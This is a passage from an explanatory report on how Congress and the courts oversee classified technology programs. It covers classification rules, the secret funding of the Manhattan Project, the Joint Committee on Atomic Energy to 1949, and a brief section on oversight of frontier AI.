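# Legislative and judicial oversight of classified technology programs

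## Classified programs and the powers of Congress and the courts

Oversight of classified technology programs is how legislators and judges check what a government does with technologies it keeps secret. In the United States, those technologies have included the atomic bomb, secret aircraft and the bulk collection of telephone records. The executive branch runs these programs and decides who may know about them, so Congress and the courts depend on the executive for the information they need to oversee it. Since the 1940s, they have developed partial remedies: small committees with privileged access, judges who read evidence in private, and laws that require officials to report. Artificial intelligence has raised the problem again, but this time private companies build the most capable systems.

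### Who classifies information, and on what authority

Presidents have set the rules for classified information since 1940, when Franklin Roosevelt issued an order to protect information about military and naval installations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023). Roosevelt cited a statute as his authority, and later presidents have cited the Constitution as well. The Supreme Court encouraged them in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), writing that the power to classify "flows primarily from this Constitutional investment of power in the President." But the Court made that remark in passing, and in *EPA v. Mink* (1973) it had suggested that Congress could write its own classification procedures. Congress has done so for nuclear weapons secrets, which form a separate legal category called Restricted Data. The Court has never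 decided how far Congress could go in regulating other classified information.

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets the general classification rules now in force. An official with "original classification authority" may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it or had someone produce it. The information must also fall into a listed category, and the official must be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. Information is classified as Confidential if the expected harm is "damage," Secret if it is "serious damage," and Top Secret if it is "exceptionally grave damage." The categories include weapons, intelligence, codes, and "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security." The ownership and control requirement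 may matter more than the list of categories for technology that companies develop with their own money, since private research does not obviously meet it.

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, inefficiency or error, or to spare anyone embarrassment. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified, but nobody can enforce that rule in court. The Information Security Oversight Office, a unit of the National Archives, polices the system. According to its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), 19 agencies reported 1,661 delegations of original classification authority. Far more people apply classification markings, because anyone who copies or summarizes a classified document must carry its classification forward, often using a written guide.

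The office's staff examined nine of those guides that year and found fault with eight. Nine is a small sample, and some of the faults were matters of form, such as a missing signature, so the count does not measure how much the government wrongly keeps secret. Three guides, however, gave no specific reasons for classifying or left the decision largely to the reader. The office's director wrote to the president of "longstanding systemic issues of overclassification." The Public Interest Declassification Board, an advisory body that Congress created in 2000, made the same complaint in its *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026).

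### Clearances and special access programs

A security clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. To gain access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know," meaning that officials judge the specific information necessary for the person's work. For example, a Top Secret clearance does not entitle an engineer who works on submarines to see Top Secret files on satellites.

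A special access program is a classified program with stricter access rules than its classification level alone would require. Under the White House order, officials may create one if a statute requires it, or if they find that the threat to specific information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. Unless the president authorizes someone else, only six senior officials and their principal deputies may create one. The six include the secretaries of defense and energy and the director of national intelligence. They must keep the number of people with access reasonably small. For extraordinarily sensitive programs, an agency head may limit the Information Security Oversight Office's access to its director.

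Under the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* section, Congress also requires the secretary of defense to report on these programs by March 1 each year to the defense committees, which are the Armed Services and Appropriations Committees of both chambers and their defense subcommittees. PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*, a plain-language summary of the statute, explains that a new program may not start until 30 days after those committees receive notice. The secretary may leave out details that would be harmful to disclose, but must then give them to the chair and the ranking minority member of each committee. A similar U.S. Code rule for nuclear weapons programs lets the administrator in charge waive the 30-day wait, case by case, on the same condition.

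Presidents have not fully accepted such rules. When Donald Trump signed a spending law in 2017 that required 30 days' notice of new special access programs, he wrote that he expected to give it in most situations "as a matter of comity," or courtesy, and that he might sometimes have to act sooner.

### What Congress can do

The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026) defines congressional oversight as the review, monitoring and supervision of federal agencies, programs and policy. Congress has several tools for this, and secrecy weakens each in a different way.

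An appropriation is a law that lets the executive spend money for a stated purpose. If the purpose is secret, most members vote on a sum without knowing what it buys. Committees can question officials in hearings, but a closed hearing has no audience and usually no outside expert to contradict the witness. A committee can also subpoena testimony or documents if someone on it knows what to request. The Senate can extract promises from senior officials before confirming them, but a senator who has never heard of a program cannot ask a nominee about it. The Government Accountability Office and the agencies' own inspectors general can audit a program's finances and performance. They need special access to audit a secret program, and their findings may stay secret as well. Congress can also pass a statute to limit or end a program, but it is hard to assemble a majority for a bill when its sponsors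 are not allowed to explain the reasons for it.

Political scientists and the Congressional Research Service divide oversight into "police patrols" and "fire alarms." A committee on patrol inspects agencies routinely, while one that relies on fire alarms waits for citizens, companies or reporters to complain before it investigates. Congress relies heavily on fire alarms, which take little effort. Classification disables most of them because the people who would complain do not know that anything has happened, so nearly all the work falls to the few members and aides who can patrol.

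Those few work under tight limits. Members of Congress need no clearance, because their constitutional office entitles them to classified information, but they rely on staff to read and explain it. *A Primer on Congressional Staff Clearances*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that these staff often lack sufficient clearances. The Congressional Research Service's *Protection of Classified Information by Congress* (2026) reports that each representative may have two cleared personal aides, neither of whom may have access to "sensitive compartmented information," the category that covers much intelligence material. Senators also get two, with a third for those on certain committees, and can ask their party's leader in the chamber for more.

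Access to classified material depends even more on a member's committee assignments than on staff. The chair of the House intelligence committee, after consulting the ranking member, can refuse a request from a member outside the committee, grant part of it, or allow only a briefing. The committee also decides whether that member may take notes or bring a cleared aide, and it may restrict access at the executive branch's request. The House Armed Services Committee's rule is more generous and lets any House member with a need to know ask to read its classified holdings.

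### What the courts can do

Judges act only when someone brings a case, and people seldom know that a secret program has affected them. A judge can read disputed evidence in private, which is called in camera review. If the judge also excludes the other side, the review is ex parte, and no opponent is there to explain why the evidence misleads. A judge can also issue an injunction, an order to stop or change a program. The plaintiff must first prove harm, but the government may be withholding the proof, in some cases under the state secrets privilege.

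The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone request records from federal agencies and sue if an agency refuses. Its first exemption, reproduced in FOIA Wiki's *Exemption 1*, covers records that an executive order allows officials to keep secret and that are "in fact properly classified." Congress added the second condition after *Mink*, in which the Supreme Court had held that judges must accept the executive's own determination. Judges now decide for themselves whether records are properly classified, and may read them in private. The requester must still argue about records that only the government and the judge have seen. The act does not cover a private company's internal files because it applies to federal agencies.

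Judges tend to use these powers sparingly. The Supreme Court observed in *Egan* that courts have traditionally been reluctant to intrude on the executive in military and national security affairs "unless Congress specifically has provided otherwise." Under that exception, Congress can instruct judges to examine whether a claim of secrecy is justified, as it did in the FOIA amendment.

### Frontier AI and what the public knows of it

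Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write, program, analyze data and answer questions on most subjects. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and other data, using many thousands of specialized chips. Automated AI research means AI systems designing, training and testing new AI systems. The systems write the code for an experiment, run it, interpret the result and choose what to try next.

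It is hard for outsiders to see how far a company has automated its research, and even insiders need a way to measure it. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) counts most of a company's research and engineering as automated when losing its AI agents would reduce productivity more than laying off half of its software engineers and researchers. The paper warns of a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so that dangerous capabilities could arrive before governments notice. It treats whether improvement would be that fast as highly uncertain.

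At the end of 2026 the public learns about frontier AI mainly from developers, government institutes and outside evaluators. Developers publish reports on their new models, often called model cards, with test results and some account of the safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute test models for risks to national security and have published findings jointly. METR, a nonprofit outside evaluator, measures how long a task AI can complete unaided. In 2025 its researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had an even chance of completing a task that would take a skilled programmer about two hours. They also found that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling roughly every seven months. Newer models can complete much longer tasks than GPT-5 could.

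This supply has gaps even without classification. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, stressed that models spend months inside a company before release. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model with gold-medal results in mathematics that it did not plan to release for months. According to Clymer and colleagues, in April 2025 the government institutes assessed models only before external release and had no way to track those that companies used internally.

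Under classification, developers could still tell their home governments promptly about catastrophic risks, as Clymer and colleagues want, but in complete secrecy. Officials might know more than they do today, but legislators on unrelated committees and reporters would lose access to information, as would independent scientists, who can now read and dispute published test results. Part of the government's own AI policy is already hidden from the public. The benchmark for designating models under Executive Order 14409 is classified, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, reported in October that the administration had not released its framework for AI models.

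### Five questions for any secret program

Whether oversight of a classified program worked depends on whom officials told and when, whether those people could understand the program, what they could do about it, and what the public eventually learned.

Voters choose representatives to consent on their behalf, and representatives cannot consent to a program they don't know about, so it matters which members of Congress are told and how many. For some covert actions, the president may inform only eight of the 535 voting members. This "Gang of Eight" consists of the party leaders of both chambers and the senior members of the two intelligence committees.

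People who are told about a program thirty days before it starts have time to object or to withhold money. If they learn of it after the money is spent and the machine is built, they can do little except assign blame.

Technology programs are particularly hard for members of Congress to understand. A member can receive an accurate briefing on reactor physics or machine learning without knowing what the briefer left out, and the clearance rules may exclude the aide who would have known. If no member could follow the briefing, consent based on it is little better than consent given without one.

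Members of Congress also need a way to act on what they learn. Every representative swears not to disclose classified information without the House's authority, so a member who discovers an abuse cannot announce it alone. The House and Senate have procedures for publishing secrets over the executive's objection. An intelligence committee votes to disclose, the president has five days to object formally, and the full chamber may then decide. As of early 2023, the Congressional Research Service had found one occasion on which the House had invoked its procedure. That was in 2018, over a Republican memorandum on surveillance, and President Trump declassified the document before the full House had to vote.

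Voters cannot judge a committee's work on a program they have never heard of, so eventual public disclosure is the only check on the overseers themselves. Disclosure can be very slow. Officials normally set a date for declassification within 10 years but may extend it to 25, with further exceptions. The commission that investigated the attacks of September 11, 2001 wanted the public to see its interviews with the president, the vice president and senior officials, but in May 2026 the Public Interest Declassification Board was still asking for their release.

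## How money for the atomic bomb was kept from most of Congress

Congress paid for the atomic bomb, but few of its members knew it. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the bomb during the Second World War, had spent about $2.2 billion by the end of the war, according to the Energy Department history *The Manhattan Project*. Most of the money paid for factories and towns in Tennessee, Washington State and New Mexico. The Constitution requires an appropriation before money can leave the Treasury, so officials needed Congress to approve the funds, and they got that approval while telling almost no members what the money was for.

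### Paying for the bomb before 1944

The government's first outlay was $6,000, in February 1940. According to *The Manhattan Project*, a federal Uranium Committee had recommended obtaining four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard, at Columbia University, wanted to use such materials to produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction.

Costs rose as the research spread to other universities. President Roosevelt could pay for this stage from emergency funds that Congress had left to his discretion, so he did not have to seek a new vote or explain the purpose. In December 1941 the committee managing the research gave the physicist Ernest Lawrence $400,000 to continue his work. Five men, none of them a member of Congress, set broad policy. *The Manhattan Project* calls them the Top Policy Group. They were Vannevar Bush, the engineer who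 ran the government's wartime science office; his deputy, James Conant; Vice President Henry Wallace; the secretary of war, Henry Stimson; and the Army's chief of staff, General George Marshall.

In 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took over building the atomic bomb project's factories, which cost far more than its laboratories. According to *The Manhattan Project*, officials wanted the security of a military service and the Corps's experience in construction. The move also placed the bomb's costs inside a budget big enough to hide them. The Military Appropriation Act for fiscal 1945 gave the Engineers about $2.2 billion for that year, roughly the total cost of the bomb (U.S. Congress, 1944).

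Roosevelt approved full-scale plants on December 28, 1942, about fourteen months before Stimson explained the project to the leaders of the House. Bush's report to the president had itemized $500 million of spending, but the decision eventually cost more than $2 billion, according to *The Manhattan Project*.

Officials spent money on the atomic bomb that Congress had appropriated under other headings. Catie Edmondson, a congressional reporter for the *New York Times* who researched the funding, said in Statecraft's 2024 interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project* that the War Department would, for example, receive money for the Corps of Engineers and spend some of it on the bomb. She could not establish exactly how officials moved the money. In the War Department's *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (1945), Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson named the Engineers' appropriations and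 "Expediting Production," an account he supervised himself, as two sources.

### The $100 line in the 1944 act

By 1944, officials feared that the project was moving too slowly and that Germany might be ahead. Edmondson told Statecraft that they decided they could no longer rely on money meant for other things and asked congressional leaders for $800 million. The leaders were to place it under "expediting production." Edmondson found the phrase dull and doubted she would have noticed it if she had been covering the bill.

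The law complicates this account. Congress appropriated only $100 for fiscal 1945 under the heading "Expediting production." Several large parts of the Army, including the Ordnance Department and the Signal Corps, received the same nominal sum. They could keep operating because another section of the act let the Army spend its fiscal 1944 appropriations for one more year and merged the old money with the new. The 1944 act had used the same heading, so the bomb's money seems to have come largely from balances that Congress had already voted. If so, the $800 million was the amount officials planned to spend, and a member who searched the new bill for a suspicious sum would not have found one.

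The wording gave officials broad discretion. They could use the account to buy land, put up structures, furnish government-owned facilities at private plants and train civilian workers, all of which the bomb project required. They could also spend it on "any other purposes" that the secretary of war thought desirable for speeding military production, without the president's specific approval of each project. Edmondson, interviewed by Statecraft, did not know whether this language would have protected officials if someone had later accused them of misusing the money. The text appears to favor the officials, since a secretary of war could easily decide that an atomic bomb plant speeded military production.

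Congress also had an open way to fund secret work. The same act contained $24 million for the Army's unforeseen expenses, which the secretary could spend by certifying that "confidential military purposes" required it. Anyone who voted for that item knew that some of the money might go to things Congress would never hear about. But the $800 million for the bomb was more than thirty times as large, and no member could have guessed from the text that the secretary had a secret project of that size.

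The House passed the bill 357 to 0 on June 15, 1944, as Voteview's *78th Congress > House > Vote 134* records. Four days later Senator Elmer Thomas of Oklahoma, who knew about the bomb, submitted the Senate Appropriations Committee's 11-page report, *War Department. Military establishment appropriation bill* (1944). The bill became law on June 28. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found no questions about the production account. One senator objected to a provision he considered unrelated to military spending.

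### The leaders' briefings

In February 1944, Stimson, Marshall and Bush briefed the leaders of the House: the Speaker, Sam Rayburn; the Democratic majority leader, John McCormack; and the Republican minority leader, Joseph Martin. In June, Stimson and Bush briefed four senators: the majority leader, Alben Barkley; the minority leader, Wallace White; and two senior members of the subcommittee that handled the Army's budget, the Democrat Elmer Thomas and the Republican Styles Bridges. Marshall had another obligation that day. According to Edmondson, Stimson wrote in his diary that he was disappointed by Marshall's absence because the general had so impressed the House leaders.

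Stimson and his colleagues told the congressional leaders what the money was for. In a memoir that Edmondson found, Thomas described learning at the Senate briefing that the government was building a bomb that a single plane could drop, with tens of thousands of times the power of TNT. The size of the secret astonished him. Stimson and his colleagues asked the leaders to hide the money and quiet any questions or debate about it.

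The leaders agreed, and Rayburn at least took the second request seriously. He later told a historian that he had seen one of the briefed congressmen talking to a reporter and looking guilty. Rayburn took the reporter aside and told him that a good American would not write about it, and the reporter never did. Edmondson could not tell whether the leaders had persuaded their colleagues before the hearings to keep quiet or whether nobody had noticed the item. The second explanation is easy to believe, because the bill listed only $100.

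Everyone involved tried to leave no trace of the briefings. One senator was invited by telephone an hour before the meeting and instructed not to tell even his own staff where he was going. This secrecy partly explains why accounts differ on how many legislators knew. Statecraft's introduction to the interview gives the number as eight, while Edmondson says "seven or eight" at one point and seven at another. In *The Shadowy Story of Oppenheimer and Congress* (2024), an episode of the *New York Times* podcast *The Daily*, she described working from "a list of the seven lawmakers" who had been told the secret. Seven is the better figure for 1944, because it matches the three representatives and four senators who attended the briefings, and neither account identifies an eighth person. The number grew in 1945, when members of the House Appropriations Committee insisted on learning more about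 the project.

In 1944 no statute required Stimson to tell anyone in Congress about the atomic bomb, but he briefed congressional leaders because he needed money for it. Congress later wrote a similar leaders-only briefing into law for covert actions, with the group known as the Gang of Eight.

### Senator Truman's inquiry

Harry Truman was better placed to discover the bomb than any other legislator outside the group of seven. He was then a senator from Missouri, and from 1941 he led a special committee that investigated waste and corruption in the defense program. A Senate resolution gave the committee subpoena power, according to the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview* with a former official who dealt with such committees.

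In June 1943 the committee began asking about land the government was acquiring near Pasco, Washington. The site would become the Hanford Engineer Works, which produced plutonium for the bomb. General Leslie Groves, the Army officer who ran the Manhattan Project, had Stimson ask Truman to leave the site out of his investigations. The Department of Energy's *Harry S. Truman* explains that Truman agreed, on the understanding that Stimson would take full responsibility for the project. Patterson recalled that the committee had also decided at one point to visit Pasco, and that the War Department had refused.

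Truman's committee did what Congress had created it to do when it noticed a large expense that nobody could explain and began to ask questions. It stopped because Truman, its chairman, accepted the word of Secretary of War Stimson in wartime. Truman did not try a subpoena, which might have failed anyway because Stimson could have appealed to the president. In exchange for stopping, Truman got a promise that Stimson would answer for the project, but no means of checking its progress.

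Roosevelt did not tell Truman about the Manhattan Project even after Truman became vice president in January 1945. Truman knew that the Pasco site was secret, but he did not know the project existed until Roosevelt died on April 12. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on April 25. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), written two days earlier, put the force of each bomb at 5,000 to 20,000 tons of TNT.

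### Engel and the visit to Oak Ridge

Albert Engel, a Republican representative from Michigan, was harder to put off. He sat on the House subcommittee that handled military appropriations, and he liked to turn up at Army sites, at his own expense, to look for waste. Edmondson, citing Thomas's memoir, writes that Engel realized something unusual was happening at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the project was enriching uranium, because the Army would not let him in or tell him why.

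Patterson described the dispute with Engel in his memorandum to Stimson of February 25, 1945. By then the project employed about 120,000 people, and members of Congress were hearing from constituents about waste and expensive housing. Patterson wrote of "growing restlessness and impatience" over the project's size and cost, and over members' lack of official information about its nature. A year earlier, he had talked Engel out of a visit.

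Two weeks before he wrote the memorandum, Patterson had gone back to Congress because the production account was running short. He asked the House subcommittee on deficiencies, which handled requests for extra funds, to let him transfer other War Department money into the account. The 1944 act had generally barred officials from increasing an account by more than a tenth through transfers, which may be why he needed permission. In a closed session, he said the money was for the Manhattan District project, which he described as most secret, undertaken at the president's direction, and of the highest importance to winning the war. When members asked how much the War Department had spent so far, he told them $1.2 billion. He refused to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee raised no objection.

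That figure is hard to reconcile with a total of $2.2 billion by the end of the war, just over six months later, because the project would have had to spend nearly half of its money in that time. The two figures may measure different things, such as payments made and sums committed.

Engel was not satisfied, and two Republicans, John Taber of New York and Richard Wigglesworth of Massachusetts, backed him. On February 24, Patterson and Groves met the three in the office of Taber, a senior member of the Appropriations Committee. Patterson scolded Engel for dictating a letter about the project to a stenographer. He told them that he did not know the nature of the work, but that Bush and other highly qualified people supported it and the country's most capable industrial companies were carrying it out. If Patterson was telling the truth, the official who supervised one of the bomb's main accounts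 could not have told Congress what it was buying.

Engel replied that, as an appropriator, he had a duty to ask what the War Department was doing with public money. He said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. The House was due to debate the deficiencies subcommittee's report that Wednesday, and he could have raised the matter on the floor. Taber and Wigglesworth, who were friendlier, suggested showing Engel a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial facilities.

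Patterson recommended giving Engel the breakdown, which he thought would satisfy him "for the time being." He also suggested that Stimson consult congressional leaders and the chairmen of the two Appropriations Committees about sending two senators and two representatives of "outstanding discretion and reliability" to see the main plants.

Roosevelt eventually approved a visit but died before it took place, so Truman had to approve it as well. Engel and a handful of other representatives then went to Oak Ridge in 1945. Groves later wrote that the visitors were so impressed that they asked whether he needed more money. Edmondson warned that some of what Groves wrote should be read with caution, and she could find no record of what Engel thought. Engel had shown that an appropriator could gain access if he was willing to make trouble in public, but it took him more than a year, and the government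 had already built the plants by the time he arrived.

### What the House subcommittee knew

Patterson's memorandum indicates that some members of Congress besides the seven leaders knew about the project. When the War Department needed new money, he wrote, its officials had "mentioned the project in a general way" in secret sessions with the House subcommittee on military appropriations, and had explained that it was the reason for the large requests for the Engineers and the production account. He and Marshall had both testified about the project off the record. Aides to the Senate Appropriations Committee, however, said that nobody ever mentioned the bomb.

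Patterson is the more reliable source on the House. He was writing privately about events of the previous year or so, to a superior who knew the facts and could correct him. He had some reason to make his dealings with Congress look orderly, but he also admitted that members could find out nothing officially, which reflected badly on the War Department. The aides' account concerns the Senate. Staff could easily have missed a conversation that officials kept off the record, particularly since the War Department had told at least one senator not to tell his own staff.

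The two accounts may both be true, because Patterson claimed only to have mentioned a project, not a bomb. The House subcommittee probably knew that the large sums it approved were for a single, very secret project, but not what the project was. Although its members knew more than the rest of the House, they still could not judge whether the project was worth the money, which is the main question an appropriations subcommittee has to answer.

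### Was the secrecy justified?

Defenders of the secrecy can argue that the war required it. Officials believed that Germany might build a bomb before the United States did, and an open debate on an $800 million request would have shown Germany how seriously the Americans took the idea. Defenders can also point out that all seven leaders agreed to help, including three Republicans, who had no reason to protect Roosevelt in an election year. Members who accepted their leaders' assurances did so by choice. After the war, Groves disclosed that congressional leaders had known about the project and had told other members that the money was part of the war effort and should not be questioned, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*.

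The objection is that the Constitution gives the power to appropriate to Congress as a whole. The 357 representatives who voted for the 1944 bill could not weigh the bomb against other uses of the money or attach conditions to the funding, and their constituents could not hold them responsible for the choice. Edmondson also doubts that officials placed much value on even the leaders' consent. She says they deferred to Congress as an equal branch of government in the meetings, but in private treated the briefings as a chore they had to complete to get the money.

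Roosevelt committed the country to full-scale plants more than a year before anyone told the Speaker of the House. Patterson was still refusing to answer appropriators' questions in February 1945, when Germany was close to defeat. Urgency is a good reason to keep a weapon out of public debate, but it explains the delay in telling the Speaker less well, and it does not explain Patterson's refusal.

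The secrecy also failed to keep the bomb hidden from the Soviet Union. On July 24, 1945, Truman told the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin's spies had already told him about the bomb, according to the Department of Energy, so he knew more about it than nearly every member of Congress who had funded it. American officials did not know this at the time, and the rules did keep the bomb secret from Japan. But withholding a secret from legislators weakens their oversight whether or not rivals learn it.

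### The five questions

Officials told seven congressional leaders about the bomb and told a few appropriations committee members about a project without naming it. The seven leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, four years after the government first spent money on it. They could still have refused further money, but that would have meant abandoning factories the Army was already building.

The legislators were poorly equipped to understand what they heard. Thomas wrote that he had never come across the words "fission" or "fusion" before the briefing. Rayburn had never heard of Bush, who had been directing the government's wartime research for years. Neither could consult a physicist or even an aide. They had no way to judge whether the bomb would work, how much it would finally cost, or what its existence would mean after the war, so they seem to have decided largely by judging whether Stimson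 and Marshall were honest and competent.

The project could not have continued for long without appropriations, but the congressional leaders could not refuse the money without provoking a crisis in the middle of a war. After approving it, they had no agreed role in supervising the project, and they had no part in deciding how to use the bomb. Truman decided that on the advice of Stimson and the Interim Committee, an advisory group he had appointed at Stimson's request. Congress gave itself a permanent role only after the war, when it created a joint committee to oversee atomic energy.

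The public learned of the bomb in August 1945, but the story of how Congress had paid for it took much longer to come out. Groves had commissioned a classified official history in late 1944, and the government took seven decades to release all of it. Aftergood (2014) reported in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* that the declassification appeared complete in July 2014, but that officials released one overlooked page that September. By 2024, the Energy Department had put the full text of all 36 volumes online, according to a department notice in the Los Alamos Daily Post, although Statecraft's interviewer suggested that year that about a third of the history was still classified.

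Even with the files open, Edmondson had to reconstruct the briefings from Stimson's diary, Thomas's memoir and Rayburn's recollections, because the legislators had worked hard to avoid leaving a written record. She could not find the appropriation bill, but a graduate student in London sent it to her after her article appeared. In *Blank Check*, the journalist Tim Weiner argued that the 1944 production account was the first "black budget," a way of hiding secret programs under innocent headings that grew during the Cold War to cover many other activities.

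## The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1946–1977

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave Congress a permanent role in the atomic bomb program, which seven congressional leaders had helped to hide during the war. The act transferred the program from the Army to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and made nuclear information secret by statute. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber, to oversee the agency. The committee came to know more about a secret technology, and to have more influence over it, than any earlier congressional committee. By the 1970s, its critics thought it was promoting the technology it was supposed to oversee.

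### Secrecy and oversight in one law

The War Department wrote the first major postwar bill on atomic energy, which would have kept the field close to the military. Truman supported the bill at first but privately turned against it because it limited his power to remove the officials in charge, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004). Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, held hearings and introduced a rival bill. General Groves opposed McMahon's bill, partly because he thought its security provisions were weak, according to *The Manhattan Project*. The House passed it 256 to 79, and Truman signed it on August 1, 1946.

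The act defined Restricted Data as all data on making or using atomic weapons, on producing the uranium and plutonium that fuel them, or on using those materials to generate power. It excepted only data that the Commission decided it could safely publish. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, and unlike other classified information it needs no official finding of harm. A physicist who worked out a bomb design at home without government money would possess Restricted Data. Under the present law, as given in Counsel Stack's *Control of Information*, information still leaves the category only when officials decide to remove it.

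Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, with separate sections on communicating, receiving, tampering with and disclosing Restricted Data. Another section covered injunctions, and the government sought one under it in 1979 to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

In 1946 members of Congress said little about the committee they were creating and argued mostly about patents and private industry. Representative Clare Boothe Luce told the House that many members were torn between their distaste for the Commission's "vast dictatorial domestic powers" and their fears for national security. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this unease made a strong overseer attractive. In their 1961 study, Harold Green and Allen Rosenthal thought the committee's creators may also have had in mind the wartime funding, which a few senior members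 had kept secret.

### The committee's powers

Section 15 of the act required the Commission to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities, a phrase Congress later reused for the intelligence committees. "Currently" was the more valuable word because the committee insisted on hearing about matters while they were still pending. In 1954 Congress extended the duty to the Defense Department's atomic work and required every other agency to answer the committee's questions about atomic energy.

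The duty had the force of law, but presidents still tested it. In March 1948 Truman barred executive agencies from releasing personnel records, which cut the committee off from the files of the Commission's employees. The Commission asked for an exception and was rebuffed, which one commissioner called "a bloody nose." *Atomic Shield*, the Commission's official history by Hewlett and Duncan, describes how the Commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, and the attorney general worked out a procedure that restored the committee's access. Truman had refused a direct request from the committee's chairman, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper, but he accepted this procedure.

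Both chambers had to refer all bills dealing primarily with atomic energy to the committee. It was the only permanent joint committee of modern times that could send legislation to the floor, and it usually sent identical bills to the House and Senate. When the chambers passed different versions, members of the same committee negotiated the compromise. This rarely happened, and the Congressional Research Service counts only four annual authorization bills that needed a formal conference.

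The committee gained control over money later. An authorization is a law that approves a program before Congress appropriates money for it. The 1946 act had authorized the Commission permanently, so the Commission took its budget straight to the appropriators. In the House, Richard Wigglesworth, one of the Republicans who had backed Albert Engel's demand for information in 1945, complained in 1947 that he had no basis for judging the request. The Commission then supplied classified figures, which he found no more helpful, and Congress cut $75 million. From 1954 the Commission needed authorization for new construction, and from 1963 for everything it did. After that, the Joint Committee reviewed the whole budget each year before the appropriators voted.

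The committee averaged about 20 staff members at a time when the law allowed most committees four professionals and six clerks. It could also borrow experts from the agencies it oversaw. In 1947 two former intelligence officers directed the staff, and by 1974 it included a retired Air Force colonel and several technical consultants. Members of Congress tended to stay on the committee for years because they could serve on it without giving up a seat on another.

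Much of the committee's influence came from waiting periods. Beginning in 1951, the Commission had to submit certain proposals to the committee and wait 30 days before acting. The requirement first covered exchanges of restricted atomic data with other countries, and Congress later added certain contracts and decisions about nuclear materials. A 1958 amendment let the two chambers reject a military cooperation agreement by a resolution that the president could not veto. The Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Simple waiting periods survived, and new special access programs require 30 days' notice.

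The committee seldom had to block anything because the Commission usually consulted it first. Senators on the committee also held hearings on nominees to the Commission. In 1958 they extracted assurances from John McCone about how he would run the agency before agreeing to confirm him. Craig Hosmer, a Republican on the committee, complained in 1960 that members and commissioners had only a "shadowy and blurred understanding" of which of them decided what.

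### The size of the stockpile

In January 1949 McMahon, who had served on the committee since it began and had just become its chairman, told an audience in Detroit that he did not know how many atomic bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. "Do we possess five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs?" he asked. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (Federation of American Scientists, 2010) describes the speech, in which McMahon said that the commissioners, senior officers and "a few others" knew the answer. In early 1947 the country probably had parts for only seven bombs, none of them completely assembled.

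It is uncertain how far the committee's members chose not to know the size of the atomic stockpile. The Commission's duty to inform them seemed to cover it, and a committee that controlled all atomic legislation could have pressed hard for the figure. Under Hickenlooper, in 1947 and 1948, the committee concentrated on plant guards, document control and the loyalty of employees. Members so worried about leaks may have been content not to ask for the most sensitive number.

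In February 1949, Lilienthal defended an unclassified report on the Commission's work before the Joint Committee. Senator Millard Tydings said the Commission should never have published a photograph of a model of a research machine. Senator Tom Connally asked why it had to "go out and blah, blah all over the country about these bombs." McMahon startled the meeting by proposing to study whether the public could be told the number of bombs. A week later, Hewlett and Duncan write, Truman told Lilienthal that the size of the stockpile was not a matter for debate.

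That summer the committee investigated the Commission after Hickenlooper accused Lilienthal of "incredible mismanagement." The hearings ran from May to August. The majority's 87-page report cleared the Commission and cited the growing stockpile as an achievement, while Hickenlooper's three-page dissent held that the Commission should have made more progress on weapons. Both sides apparently argued over the pace of bomb production without knowing the stockpile total, which would have helped to settle the dispute. In late September William Borden, the committee's staff director, was still raising the question of access to stockpile information.

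The committee eventually got such information but kept it from other members of Congress. Senator Stuart Symington served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years without learning how many atomic weapons the military had or where it kept them. According to press accounts cited by the Congressional Research Service, he sought a seat on the Joint Committee to find out, and learned the answers only after he joined in 1971.

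### The hydrogen bomb decision

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane over the North Pacific picked up radioactivity from the first Soviet atomic test. American officials alerted the British on September 9 so that they could sample the same air. The commissioners knew they had a duty to tell the committee, but they waited for firmer evidence, and then Truman reserved the decision for himself. He told McMahon on September 22, and the other members heard the next morning, just before the White House told the press. The committee was supposed to be "currently" informed, but it got the news two weeks after the British, and section 15 set no penalty for the delay.

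The committee wanted a dramatic response. On September 28, Lilienthal proposed speeding up the existing program, but McMahon believed that the country could never have enough atomic bombs. The next morning, McMahon read out a report in which Borden called for a concerted effort to build a hydrogen bomb that a nuclear-powered airplane would carry. A hydrogen bomb, then known as the "Super," gets its energy from fusing light atoms. Officials thought its explosion might equal that of a million tons of TNT.

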